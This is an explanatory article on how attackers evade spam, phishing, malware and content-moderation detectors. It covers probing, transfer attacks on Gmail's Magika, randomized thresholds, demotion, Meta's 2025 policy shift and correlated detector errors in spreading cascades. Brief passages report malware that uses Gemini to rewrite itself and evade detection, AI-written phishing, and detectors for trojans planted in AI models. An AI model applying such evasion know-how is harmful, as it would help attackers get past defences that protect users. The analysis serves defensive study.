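An attacker with full access has the detector's parameters and can compute how any change to the content would affect the detector's output without sending anything. Attackers can get this access when a company publishes its model or installs it on users' machines.

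An attacker who sees scores has to send probes but learns something from each one. Disguising only "mortgage" in the loan advertisement lowers its odds from 72 to 18. The filter still blocks the advertisement at a threshold of 10, but the attacker now knows that the word multiplied the odds by four. An attacker who sees only pass or block decisions would see "blocked" both before and after the change. Lowd and Meek's result covers this harder case, so hiding the scores increases the number of probes an attacker needs but doesn't make evasion impossible.

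The attacker's position is hardest when they get no verdict and can only watch whether the item spreads. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls systems like this invisible, because an ordinary user may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. It gives the example of Facebook's spam defences, which have four layers that examine whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine, how the account behaves, and finally what it posts. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. The response may be a ban, a removal, a test of whether the user is human, or no immediate action, and identical posts can get different responses.

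An attacker learns less from a post's reach than from the detector's verdict. Suppose that 30% of a spammer's posts get at least one share when the platform leaves them alone, and 10% do when it limits who sees them. A post is then only about 1.3 times (0.9/0.7) as likely to get no shares when it is suppressed as when it is left alone. After ten posts in a row with no shares, the odds favour suppression by about 12 to 1. The attacker therefore needs around ten posts to learn what one clear verdict would have shown, and must also keep those posts equally interesting.

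### Tuning against a substitute

An attacker who can't probe freely may train a substitute detector on similar data, find an item that passes it, and send that item to the real one. Researchers call this transfer. It works because detectors trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features.

In the loan example, misspelling "refinance" lowers the odds on the substitute filter to 8, so the message passes at a threshold of 10. If the real filter had been trained on slightly different mail and gave "mortgage" a ratio of 6 instead of 4, the same message would have odds of 12 and fail. Disguising "mortgage" as well lowers the odds to 2 on both filters. An attacker can often make up for an inaccurate substitute by changing more words than are needed to pass it, though the extra changes further degrade the message.

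*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker gains from having an exact copy of a model used in Gmail. Gmail used the model, called Magika, to identify each attachment's file type and help send it to a suitable malware scanner, so a misidentified file could go to a scanner that was not built for it. Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail used. An attacker with full access to the model could make it misidentify about 90% of files by changing ten bytes. When the attacker worked from one substitute model instead, which differed from Magika only in the random choices made during training, changing ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time. Changes that fooled many substitutes at once brought the rate back up towards that of a direct attack.

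Nasr and colleagues then looked for differences that would stop transfer. Hiding which parts of a file the model reads was not enough, because an attacker could train up to 4,096 substitutes with different guesses and succeed more than 90% of the time. Scrambling the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, a defence Google put into Gmail, worked much better because there are too many possible keys to cover. An attacker with 512 substitutes trained on other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time. The key does not stop an attacker from probing the deployed model directly, which Nasr and colleagues found more successful than transfer.

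Attacks can also look stronger in papers than they are against commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* cites reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 probes against image classifiers, but finds attacks less effective in tests on real cloud services. It attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers run experiments.

### Research attacks and real attackers

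Much of the research uses gradients, which measure how fast a detector's score changes with each feature and so show an attacker which changes help most. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that real attackers had little use for gradients. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and 20% tested a real system.

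Apruzzese and colleagues' field evidence was the 100 altered phishing pages that NIST describes. The most common tactics were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Another 16 pages left out the company's name, which might be evasion or carelessness. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove how anyone made the pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which showed some of the pages to users, repeats that caution.

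The researchers took their pages from a queue of cases the detector was uncertain about. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident benign score and never entered that queue. The sample therefore shows that crude tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but not how often more sophisticated ones succeed.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors that returned scores. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 probes. The team that used 320 finished on the last of 42 days, partly because it waited to see how its rivals did. One person working alone used 608 probes and finished by day 12. Much of the theory measures attacks by counting probes, which leaves out the attacker's time and skill. Coding agents have since reduced the human labour, so an attacker today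 would probably need less time than the 2021 teams did.

Incident collections provide little further evidence. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases and finds that academics without malicious aims carried out some of them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can't normally query the detector, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of gradient use. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because items made with gradients aren't marked as such. The economic argument is stronger, since an attacker who can get through by blurring a logo has no reason to do anything harder. Magika was an exception because its published parameters made a gradient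 attack the easy option.

### Spam, phishing and malware in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made rewording easy, and the best measurement of their use in malicious email comes from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The researchers didn't know which emails a language model had written, so they assumed that people wrote nearly all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). They counted any older message that their software labelled as AI-written as a mistake, which gave them an error rate for the later mail. They cautiously estimated that in April 2025 language models wrote at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender poses as a colleague or supplier.

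*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that AI wrote 51% of spam emails in general, but the sample contains only emails that Barracuda had detected. The true share is higher if AI-written spam evades Barracuda's products more often than other spam does, and lower if it is easier to catch.

The figures are even weaker evidence of the senders' intent. The researchers found that senders used language models to polish their wording and to produce several versions of the same message. The senders may have wanted several versions to get past a filter that recognises repeated text, or to test which wording readers respond to. To show that they intended to evade the filter, a study would have to link each sender's changes to earlier verdicts and find that the sender reworded messages after one was blocked but not after one got through.

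Language models can also be worth using just to get more readers to click. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that phishing emails tailored with information from web searches got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The difference was the same whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so it came from the personal details.

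Real phishing seems to make little use of personalisation. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) classifies 3,937 of 6,000 emails from a database of reported phishing as spear phishing, which targets particular people. Only 8.6% of those were personalised, compared with 75–92% of emails that the researchers generated from public social media posts. Such a low figure suggests that the study counted some untargeted emails as spear phishing. The database also consists of emails that people recognised and reported, so it may lack the most convincing ones.

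A fraudster who uses a language model only to correct a message's grammar could also evade filters without thinking about them. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), filters based on fixed rules and features such as keywords do significantly worse once a language model has rephrased the mail.

Intent is easier to infer in malware, where some changes serve little purpose except evasion. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes files that do the same thing but each have a different hash, the short fingerprint that blocklists use to recognise known files. The different hashes defeat exact matching, but they are weak evidence that the files would evade a learned detector that examines what a file does. The article also reports that 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025 were conversational, asking for a reply or a routine business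 action. Such emails can work without a link or attachment, which leaves some detectors with nothing to inspect.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described malware in active use that calls on AI to alter its behaviour while running. A post by a member of the team, *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, adds that an experimental program called PROMPTFLUX uses Google's Gemini model to try to modify itself and evade detection, but doesn't report how well this works. In February 2026, the group reported that AI had made attackers more productive in reconnaissance, deception and malware development, and by May it was describing use of AI on an industrial scale. Its evidence comes from security incidents that Google's staff investigated, from Gemini and from the group's own research, so it would mostly miss attackers who run their own models and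 whose intrusions nobody discovers.

### What secrecy gains and what honest users lose

If most attackers work by low-effort trial and error, a defender gains something by making trials less informative. Apruzzese and colleagues argue in their slides on the 2022 paper that defences which work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common. Restrictions on what attackers can learn differ in their benefits and in whom they burden.

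Hiding scores stops an attacker from learning which failed changes were nearly good enough, but it also withholds that information from honest senders. A small business whose invoices go to the spam folder can't tell whether the cause is a word, a link or its mail server, so it has little to put in an appeal. Explaining decisions privately to senders with an established record would reduce this harm, though it would also give attackers more reason to take over those senders' accounts.

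Delayed verdicts mainly affect attackers who need one answer before choosing the next probe. In the example with 1,000 features, the search took seven rounds of up to 2,000 probes each. If verdicts arrive a day late, the search takes a week, and the service may retrain its detector in the meantime. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about one version would help against the next.

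A service can block an item immediately and tell the sender later. But an attacker with a test account on the receiving side will see at once that nothing arrived. To hide the block from that attacker, the service would have to let the item through for a while. With a reproduction number of 1.6 and one round of forwarding a day, a three-day wait would expose an average of about eight more people for each initial recipient. Silent blocking also harms honest senders, who may assume that a wrongly blocked urgent message got through.

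Limiting how many messages each account can send forces an attacker to use more accounts. At 100 messages a day, 20 accounts can send 2,000 probes in a day. If new accounts may send only five, the attacker needs 400. Facebook combines such limits with other signals, and may lower the limit for an account that looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block. The limits also restrict new users, community groups that write to many people at once, and anyone who can't or won't prove their identity to get a higher limit. A detector can also reject probes that closely resemble earlier ones, although *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) disputes how well this works. Such a check could also block an honest user who sends several drafts of the same document.

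Gmail's secret key has much less effect on ordinary users. The version Google deployed adds less than a microsecond per file, and Nasr and colleagues report little loss of accuracy. By contrast, when they trained the model on altered files to withstand changes of up to 15 bytes, its accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to below 90%. A key is also easier to protect than an entire design, because the defender can train a new model with a new key if the old one leaks. Google could therefore keep Magika's code open, which had allowed outside researchers to study the weakness.

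## Why does changing the threshold not end the contest?

Even when attackers can study a detector, the defender can still change its threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more malicious items, but benign items usually outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate produces many false positives.

Suppose a service handles a million items, of which 1,000 are malicious. At a low threshold, the detector catches 900 of these but also flags 1% of the 999,000 benign items (its false-positive rate). That is about 10,000 items, so eleven of every twelve flagged items are benign. If the service raises the threshold until the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the detector flags only about 100 benign items, but suppose it also catches only 600 malicious ones. If each miss reaches five people on average, as it does at a reproduction number of 0.8, the 300 extra misses reach 1,500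 people.

The same errors can look rare or common, depending on whether the service divides them by all posts or only by the posts it removed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of posts, and about one in ten of those removals was a mistake. A rate of 0.1% would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

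### Just below the line

These calculations assume that malicious items keep the same scores wherever the threshold is, but adaptive attackers change their items to lower the scores. If the mail service lowers its threshold from 10 to 5, the filter catches the "re.fin.ance" message, which has odds of 8, until the spammer disguises "mortgage" too. The spammer only has to find this disguise once, but the filter keeps blocking legitimate messages with odds between 5 and 10 every day, because their senders don't adapt. The lower threshold still stops spammers who never adapt, and the second disguise makes the advertisement harder to read.

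An attacker can also learn a fixed threshold and stay just within it. In *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014) describe an attacker guessing passwords to break into a server. The defender inspects any address that exceeds a set number of login attempts per second. An attacker who knows that number, perhaps from running a copy of the detection system, guesses as fast as the limit allows. Lisý and colleagues argue that the threshold with the lowest expected loss from errors on existing data is no longer the best choice once attackers respond to it.

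### Posting at the limit

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, model the same behaviour among social media users. As in other models of strategic classification, the platform publishes its filter first. A user wants to gain visibility by following a harmful trend, such as election misinformation, without losing the post. The post that the user originally has in mind is a point x, and the one they publish is a point z. The trend has a direction and a strength, e. If the filter passes the post, the user's payoff is

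z·e − c‖z − x‖²

The first term is the gain from following the trend. The second is the penalty for distorting the original, which grows with the square of the distance between x and z. A user whose post the filter removes gets no gain but still incurs the penalty for any distortion.

Without a filter, a user's best post is x + e/(2c). A post at distance d from this ideal lowers the payoff by c × d². If the filter blocks the ideal post, the user therefore does best with the nearest permitted post, which is the ideal's projection onto the filter's boundary.

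In one dimension, where higher numbers mean more extreme posts, let x = 0, e = 1 and c = 0.25. The user's payoff from posting at z is then z − 0.25z², which peaks at 1 when z = 2. If the platform sets a limit of 1.5, the user posts at exactly 1.5 and receives 0.94, only 6% less than without the limit.

With the same e and c, every user's ideal is 2 above their original, so anyone whose original lies between −0.5 and 1.5 also posts at the limit of 1.5. Users whose originals lie beyond the limit but below about 3.9 post there too, because they lose less by toning the post down than they gain from keeping it visible. More extreme users publish their originals, and the filter removes them. If the platform tightens the limit to 1, posts gather at 1 instead. Real users know the limit less precisely, so their posts would gather near it rather than exactly on it.

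### Placing the line where the posts are

Ahmadi and colleagues think that a platform can use this gathering. They measure distortion as the squared distance between the original and the published post, counting only users whose originals were within the rules. In the example, the limit of 1.5 reduces distortion from 4 to 2.25. A limit of 3 would have no effect on this user. With a limit of −1, the user would publish the original and have it removed, because toning it down that far isn't worth the effort. The reduction is therefore greatest when the boundary runs through a region dense with posts, where many users hold back to stay within it.

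That is also where a filter affects the most speech. Ahmadi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with posts spread evenly over a disc and a straight boundary that moves across it in the direction of the trend. As the boundary moves outwards, the platform allows a growing share of the content, while the reduction in distortion rises and then falls.

They therefore look for the boundary that reduces distortion most while blocking the ideal posts of no more than a set share of users. This problem is NP-hard even when the boundary is a straight line or flat surface. It resembles placing a flat surface so that it touches as many points as possible, with a required number of points left on each side. In practice, they replace the cap with a penalty for each user whose ideal post the filter would block, and adjust the penalty until the result is acceptable. On invented sets of 500 posts, this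 method produced the same kind of trade-off as the disc. They did not test it on real posts or users.

Whether it helps to have posts cluster at the limit depends on what the score measures. In this model, a post that moves back to the limit is milder, but a spammer who writes "re.fin.ance" lowers the message's score without making it less harmful. Clustering may therefore suit a platform that wants to moderate how extreme posts are, but for a spam filter it mostly means more borderline cases. The model also assumes that users who follow a trend depart from what they wanted to express, which is doubtful for people who join a political trend because they believe in it.

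The number of removed posts can understate how much moderation reduces free expression, because some people stop posting. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform that removes toxic posts regardless of their politics. With fewer toxic posts, civil posts reach more readers. For someone in the political minority, most of those extra readers are opponents who may respond with hostility, so civil members of the minority post less. The effect requires strong animosity between the groups and a clear majority. The result is theoretical, but a count of wrongful removals would not include the posts these people decide not to write.

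### Unpredictable thresholds

If attackers stay just below a known limit, the defender can vary the limit unpredictably. Suppose the password guesser gains 1 for each guess per second, but loses 10 instead if the defender notices and blocks the address. With a fixed limit of 20 guesses per second, the attacker makes 20 and gains 20. If the defender lowers the limit to 10 on a random 40% of days, guessing at 20 yields 20 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4, or 8 on average. Guessing at 10 is always safe and yields 10, so the attacker slows down to 10.

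A permanent limit of 10 would slow the attacker just as much, but the defender would then have to inspect many more users who had only forgotten their passwords. Under the random rule, the defender does this extra work on only 40% of days. Lisý and colleagues find the same effect in their general model, using error rates from a network intrusion detection system. Randomizing over several thresholds made attackers choose weaker attacks and substantially lowered the defender's expected loss. The ideal mixture can involve infinitely many thresholds, but they show that a moderate number gets close. Their model assumes that all adaptive attackers have the same rewards and penalties.

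Dritsoula and colleagues consider every possible detector, not just a given set of thresholds. They prove that the defender loses nothing by using only thresholds on the attacker's reward, which flag any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than a certain amount. The defender must usually choose that amount at random. In their numerical example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times, gains 1 from each hit, and loses 120 if detected. Over most of the range in which the defender randomizes, each additional hit raises the probability of detection by 1/120. It therefore adds 1 to the reward and 1 to the expected loss (120 × 1/120), so the attacker gains nothing from it. The attacker's best reply is to imitate benign users, choosing most of the high-reward behaviours in proportion to how often benign users show them.

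This result assumes that attackers keep the reward even when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues say this assumption suits fake news that has already spread or a malicious app that has already collected people's data. They accept that it does not suit spam filtering, since nobody reads a message the filter has blocked. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) extends this kind of model to a defender who is uncertain about the attacker, and the best defence is still to choose randomly among thresholds.

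### Choosing between two detectors

A defender can also switch at random between whole detectors. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) study how often to use each of two detectors when one is more accurate. In their models, the best strategy is usually either to use both equally or to use only the better one, rather than to use both but favor the better one.

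A defender with two detectors should use each half the time against a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts one item to evade one detector. Otherwise, the attacker would target whichever detector the defender used more. The detectors' accuracy on ordinary mail doesn't affect this choice, because the attacker always finds an item that the targeted detector gets wrong. Against an indiscriminate attack, which alters a broad range of items without selecting particular ones, the defender should usually use only the more accurate detector. Vorobeychik and Li think most spam is closer to an indiscriminate attack and spear phishing is closer to a targeted one.

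Even against a targeted attack, the defender may gain little by switching between detectors. Suppose the two detectors disagree on 20% of items and the defender uses each half the time. An item crafted to evade the first always passes that one and passes the second 80% of the time, so the attack succeeds in 90% of cases. Accurate detectors tend to agree with each other, so the better they are, the less the defender gains by switching. Vorobeychik and Li saw this in emails from Enron, where they gave each of two detectors half of the features. Switching made the defence harder to copy, but the advantage faded when the detectors had more training data.

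*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) reports a result more favourable to defenders, using a collection of 2,000 emails. A single fixed detector correctly classified 66.1% of messages altered to evade it. A defence that switched between two detectors with different features correctly classified 86.8% of attack mail. The attacks were simulated, so the result doesn't show how long real spammers would take to adjust.

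*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that for any fixed detector, some randomized detector does better against the worst possible attack. This doesn't contradict Vorobeychik and Li, because their defender can choose from only two given detectors and their indiscriminate attacker is much weaker than the worst case.

### Luck and repeated tries

Randomizing the threshold means treating similar items differently. Suppose a mail filter uses a threshold of 5 or 10 at random, and two small firms send nearly identical invoices that both score 7. The filter blocks one and delivers the other, and nothing in their content explains why. This is less unfair if crossing the threshold leads to an inspection, as in the password example, because an innocent user then faces a delay instead of losing a message.

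Attackers can also get past a randomized rule by trying repeatedly. If the rule blocks each copy of a message independently with 60% probability, the chance that at least one of five copies gets through is 92%. If recipients forward the message, one copy may be enough for it to spread. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who submits each probe several times and discards those that get inconsistent answers. The attacker can then use the remaining probes to learn where the detector is reliable, without being misled by the randomness as a naive attacker would be.

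A defender can make one random choice for each item and apply it to every exact copy, but a slightly reworded copy would get a new choice. Repeated attempts are less of a problem when the attacker loses a lot with each failure. In the password example, the random limit works because the attacker loses 10 when the defender blocks the address. If the attacker can replace a blocked address without losing anything, guessing at 20 yields 20 × 0.6, or 12, which is more than the 10 from guessing slowly, so the attacker speeds up again. Random thresholds therefore work better when attackers risk something valuable, such as an established account, than when accounts are disposable.

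### Reducing reach near the line

A platform can also make the penalty gradual, which platforms call demotion. It shows a post to fewer people the closer the post comes to the removal threshold, instead of leaving everything below the threshold alone.

In a November 2018 note, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with content on average as it gets close to the line between what is allowed and what is prohibited, "no matter where we draw the lines". According to the Facebook research he cited, they do so even when they say afterwards that they didn't like the content. He wrote that the pattern held in almost every category, including revealing photos that stopped short of nudity and offensive posts that stopped short of hate speech. The note's text appears in Facebook's *info FB nav misinfo working group call* (2020), an email that the Dutch health ministry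 released.

If that is right, a hard threshold gives people a reason to post just below it. Zuckerberg argued that moving the line would create the same incentive at the new one. Facebook instead planned to train detectors to recognise borderline content, and to reduce that content's distribution so that more sensational posts would reach fewer people. The plan also covered recommendations of groups and pages.

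The one-dimensional example shows that the shape of the penalty matters. Suppose the platform shows posts up to 1 to everyone and then cuts distribution steeply, until a post at 1.5 reaches nobody. If the gain from following the trend falls in proportion to distribution, users who start from 0, 0.5 or 1 all do best at exactly 1. They now gather where the cut begins instead of at the limit.

If the cut instead starts at 0 and deepens steadily up to 1.5, the user who starts from 0 posts at about 0.55 and the one who starts from 1 posts at about 0.82. Their posts are no longer gathered together, but the first loses 36% of its distribution and the second loses 55%, though both are well within the rules. A gradual penalty prevents gathering only by reducing the reach of a lot of permitted content.

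Demotion can stop content from spreading by forwarding without deleting it. If a platform shows a post to half as many contacts at each step, a reproduction number of 1.6 falls to 0.8, and a cascade that could have kept growing will die out. Mistakenly demoting a benign post also does less damage than deleting it. But, as with silent blocking, the author may never find out that the post was demoted.

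The engagement pattern remains the company's own claim, and Zuckerberg's note gives no figures for it. He says revealing photos got more engagement before Facebook changed their distribution, which implies that the change worked, but he doesn't say by how much. An independent test would need the platform's score and the engagement for each post, and would have to separate what readers prefer from what the ranking system showed them.

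### Meta raises the threshold

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced in a video that Meta would move in the other direction and require much higher confidence before its filters removed content (transcribed in Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). Meta would also stop scanning for less serious violations and wait for users to report them. Zuckerberg argued that wrongly removing even 1% of posts affects millions of people. He called the change a trade-off and conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

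Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reports that Meta also announced in the same week that it was ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and that it would require greater confidence for the rest.

Meta's first figures after the change showed a 50% reduction in mistakes, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in the United States at more than 75%. Social Media Today objects that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes anyway. The objection is sound, because if one removal in ten is wrong, cutting removals from 100 to 50 cuts mistakes from ten to five without making the detector more accurate.

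Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is the better measure. Meta first published it for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. In that quarter, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of around 91% and 92% for the end of June 2026.

What the filters miss is harder to measure. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to posts that break its rules, and reports that it has stayed steady in most categories. Engadget notes rises in violent content and in bullying and harassment on Facebook in the first report after the change. Later figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook went down and up again:

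| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The fourth-quarter figure and its explanation come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If Meta is right about the causes, we can learn little from the series about the higher threshold. Meta also relaxed some of its rules in January 2025, and content those changes allowed no longer counts as a violation, however many people see it.

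The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, made the largest outside measurement. It analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before the change and the six months after, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). Threats of violence rose from 1,800 to 7,600, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. ASIS International reports that the total number of abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000.

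Those increases are partly due to volume. Ynet reports that the number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million after Meta began recommending more political content. As a share of all comments, threats rose from 0.08% to 0.14%, an increase of about two-thirds, and abusive comments overall rose from 1.1% to 1.4%. These increases are still substantial, but much smaller than the headline fourfold rise.

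The researchers used language models to find the abusive comments and reported an accuracy of about 79% after manual checks. If 79% is the share of flagged comments that people confirmed as abusive, about one in five of the counted comments was not abusive. Such errors would inflate the counts in both periods, so they wouldn't create an increase unless they became more common. Meta questioned the report's conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

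Ynet also reports that Meta's automatic removals fell by about half, from 35 million items in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million, too little to make up for the drop. But Meta changed its threshold, rules, scanning and recommendations at about the same time, so these figures can't be used to isolate the threshold's effect. Researchers would need the detectors' scores for posts before and after January 2025 to tell whether people responded by posting closer to the new threshold, and Meta has not published them.

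## What changes when content passes from node to node?

Moving a threshold changes how often a detector catches an item at a single check. The detector checks a forwarded item again at each node it reaches, so a small change in the detector can determine whether the item keeps spreading.

In the simplest model, an item that passes the detector at one node goes on to k further nodes, and the detector at each of those catches it with probability p. The reproduction number is the number of forwards multiplied by the share that get through:

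R = k(1 − p)

If each recipient forwards an item to k others and detectors catch each copy with probability p, the cascade is certain to die out once p exceeds 1 − 1/k. That threshold is two-thirds for three forwards per recipient, 95% for 20, and 99% for 100.

Suppose k is 3 and p is 0.7. R is then 0.9, and an item that gets past one detector gets past ten on average, counting the first. If the attacker rewords the item so that each detector catches it only 60% of the time, R rises to 1.2. About 56% of such cascades still die out by chance, but the rest keep growing until they run short of new recipients. If the rewording also makes the item duller, so that people forward it to an average of 2.2 others instead of 3, R is 0.88, slightly lower than before the rewording.

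A disguise helps the attacker only if it raises the share of copies that get through by a larger factor than it reduces the number of forwards. Here the share rose from 0.3 to 0.4, so the attacker breaks even if forwards fall by a quarter, from 3 to 2.25. Whether a real disguise loses that many forwards has to be measured.

How much a better detector helps also depends on R. Raising p from 0.7 to 0.8 cuts the average cascade from 10 nodes to 2.5, while raising it further to 0.9 cuts the average only to 1.4.

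People in real networks have different numbers of contacts. Suppose nine people in ten have two contacts and the tenth has twelve, so the average is three. If people are connected at random, 40% of forwards arrive at one of these hubs, because hubs hold 40% of all the connections. If every recipient forwards the item to everyone except the sender, hubs pass it to 11 people and the rest pass it to one, so each forward leads to five more on average. A detector that catches the same share of copies at every node would have to catch 80% to stop the spread, compared with 50% if everyone had exactly three contacts. But a defender who stopped every copy at the hubs would bring R down to 0.6 without checking the other 90% of nodes.

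### Checks that fail together

The formula for R assumes that detectors make their mistakes independently, so that each check is another chance to catch the item. If five detectors each independently catch an item with probability 0.3, the item gets past all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Five copies of the same detector give the same result on the same item, so the probability stays at 0.7.

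Most real sets of detectors fall somewhere between. Suppose 40% of malicious items fool every detector, and each detector independently catches half of the others. Each detector still catches 30% overall, but the chance of a malicious item getting past all five is now about 42%. Adding more detectors of the same kind can't bring it below 40%.

Identical detectors also undermine the branching calculation. If k is 3 and every node runs the same detector, which catches 70% of malicious items, 70% of those items stop at the first check. The other 30% spread with a reproduction number of 3, as if there were no detectors. An attacker who can test messages beforehand will send one that passes.

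Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, provide data that allow a comparison with independence. They trained seven detectors of different types on text messages and altered spam in several ways, including replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. They then combined the verdicts under three rules. If a message is blocked whenever any detector flags it, the result is the same as if it had to cross seven nodes in turn. The combinations caught these shares of the spam with lookalike letters:

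| Number of detectors | Any one flags it | A majority flag it | All flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.4% | 45.4% | 18.4% |
| 5 | 85.0% | 31.6% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 85.0% | 17.6% | 2.0% |

Individually, the seven detectors caught between 6.6% and 72.4% of this spam. If their errors had been independent, at least one of them would have flagged about 94.5%. Together they flagged 85.0%, so nearly three times as many messages got through as independence would predict. The last two detectors added nothing to that total. Using several detectors still helped a good deal, since the best one alone missed 27.6% and all seven together missed 15.0%. The spammer in this test applied standard alterations. Searching for one that fooled all seven detectors would probably have made their errors coincide more.

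Salman and colleagues chose detectors with different designs because earlier research found that an altered text that fools one model often fails against another. Tokenization, the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it, had the largest influence on this. Checks that examine different evidence should differ even more in what fools them. A text message may go through a mobile operator's firewall, which checks routing and volume, then a filter that checks its content, then an app on the phone that may also check the sender's reputation. Swapping letters in the message doesn't change the routing that the firewall checks.

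Buying detectors from different companies is a less reliable way to get independent checks. *MalDICT* (2023), a collection of malware data sets, includes verdicts from 11 antivirus products that use the same BitDefender engine to varying degrees. Some companies also copy one another's results, so *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus verdicts, counts matching labels from related products as one vote. *A Large Scale Study and Classification of VirusTotal Reports* (2022) found strong correlations among services that scan web addresses, and warns that these can mislead anyone who counts how many services flag an address.

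Detectors built on language models may have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make the same mistakes more often when they come from one developer, share a base architecture, or are more accurate. That study used multiple-choice questions, not malicious content. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports an average correlation above 0.6 between pairs of detectors for hidden malicious behaviour planted in AI models. That number alone doesn't show how much redundancy is lost, because good detectors also agree when they are right. But combining the detectors often worked poorly on new data, and the report suggests that shared errors may be one reason.

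Repeated checks also affect benign items. If five independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of benign items, together they flag 4.9% of them. Reach can fall by a larger percentage than the error rate. A community notice with a reproduction number of 0.95 reaches 20 people on average. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of copies, the reproduction number falls to about 0.90 and the notice reaches about ten people.

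Correlated errors are an advantage for benign content. Identical detectors with a 1% false-positive rate block the same 1% of benign items at the first check and let the rest through at every later one. With independent detectors, a benign item that passes one check can still be blocked at the next. Diverse detectors therefore stop more legitimate content as well as more malicious content. Salman and colleagues accept this tradeoff and recommend settings that protect more strongly against false positives for bank messages and one-time passcodes than for traffic heavy with marketing.

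### A different threshold at each node

In the 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets past the detector. Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, instead measure the attacker's gain by the number of people the message reaches. Their attacker chooses the message's content and where in the network to release it, and the defender can set a different detector at each node.

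Content affects spread in this model through the time a message takes to cross each edge. That time is random and follows a Rayleigh distribution, which has a single peak and a tail of long delays. For a message with features x and an edge with weights w, the density is

f(t) = t(w·x) exp(−t²(w·x)/2)

Here w·x means multiplying each feature by the edge's weight for it and adding the results. The chance that the message crosses the edge within time t is 1 − exp(−t²(w·x)/2). If w·x is 1, the message has a 39% chance of crossing within one unit of time. If the attacker rewrites the message so that w·x is 2, the chance rises to 63%.

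The message reaches each node by whichever route is fastest, and it counts as arriving only if the total time falls within a fixed window. Yu and colleagues include the window because people lose interest in old news. A detector that flags the message at a node stops it from spreading further through that node. Yu and colleagues write σ(i, Θ, x) for the expected number of nodes that message x reaches from node i when the detectors have settings Θ.

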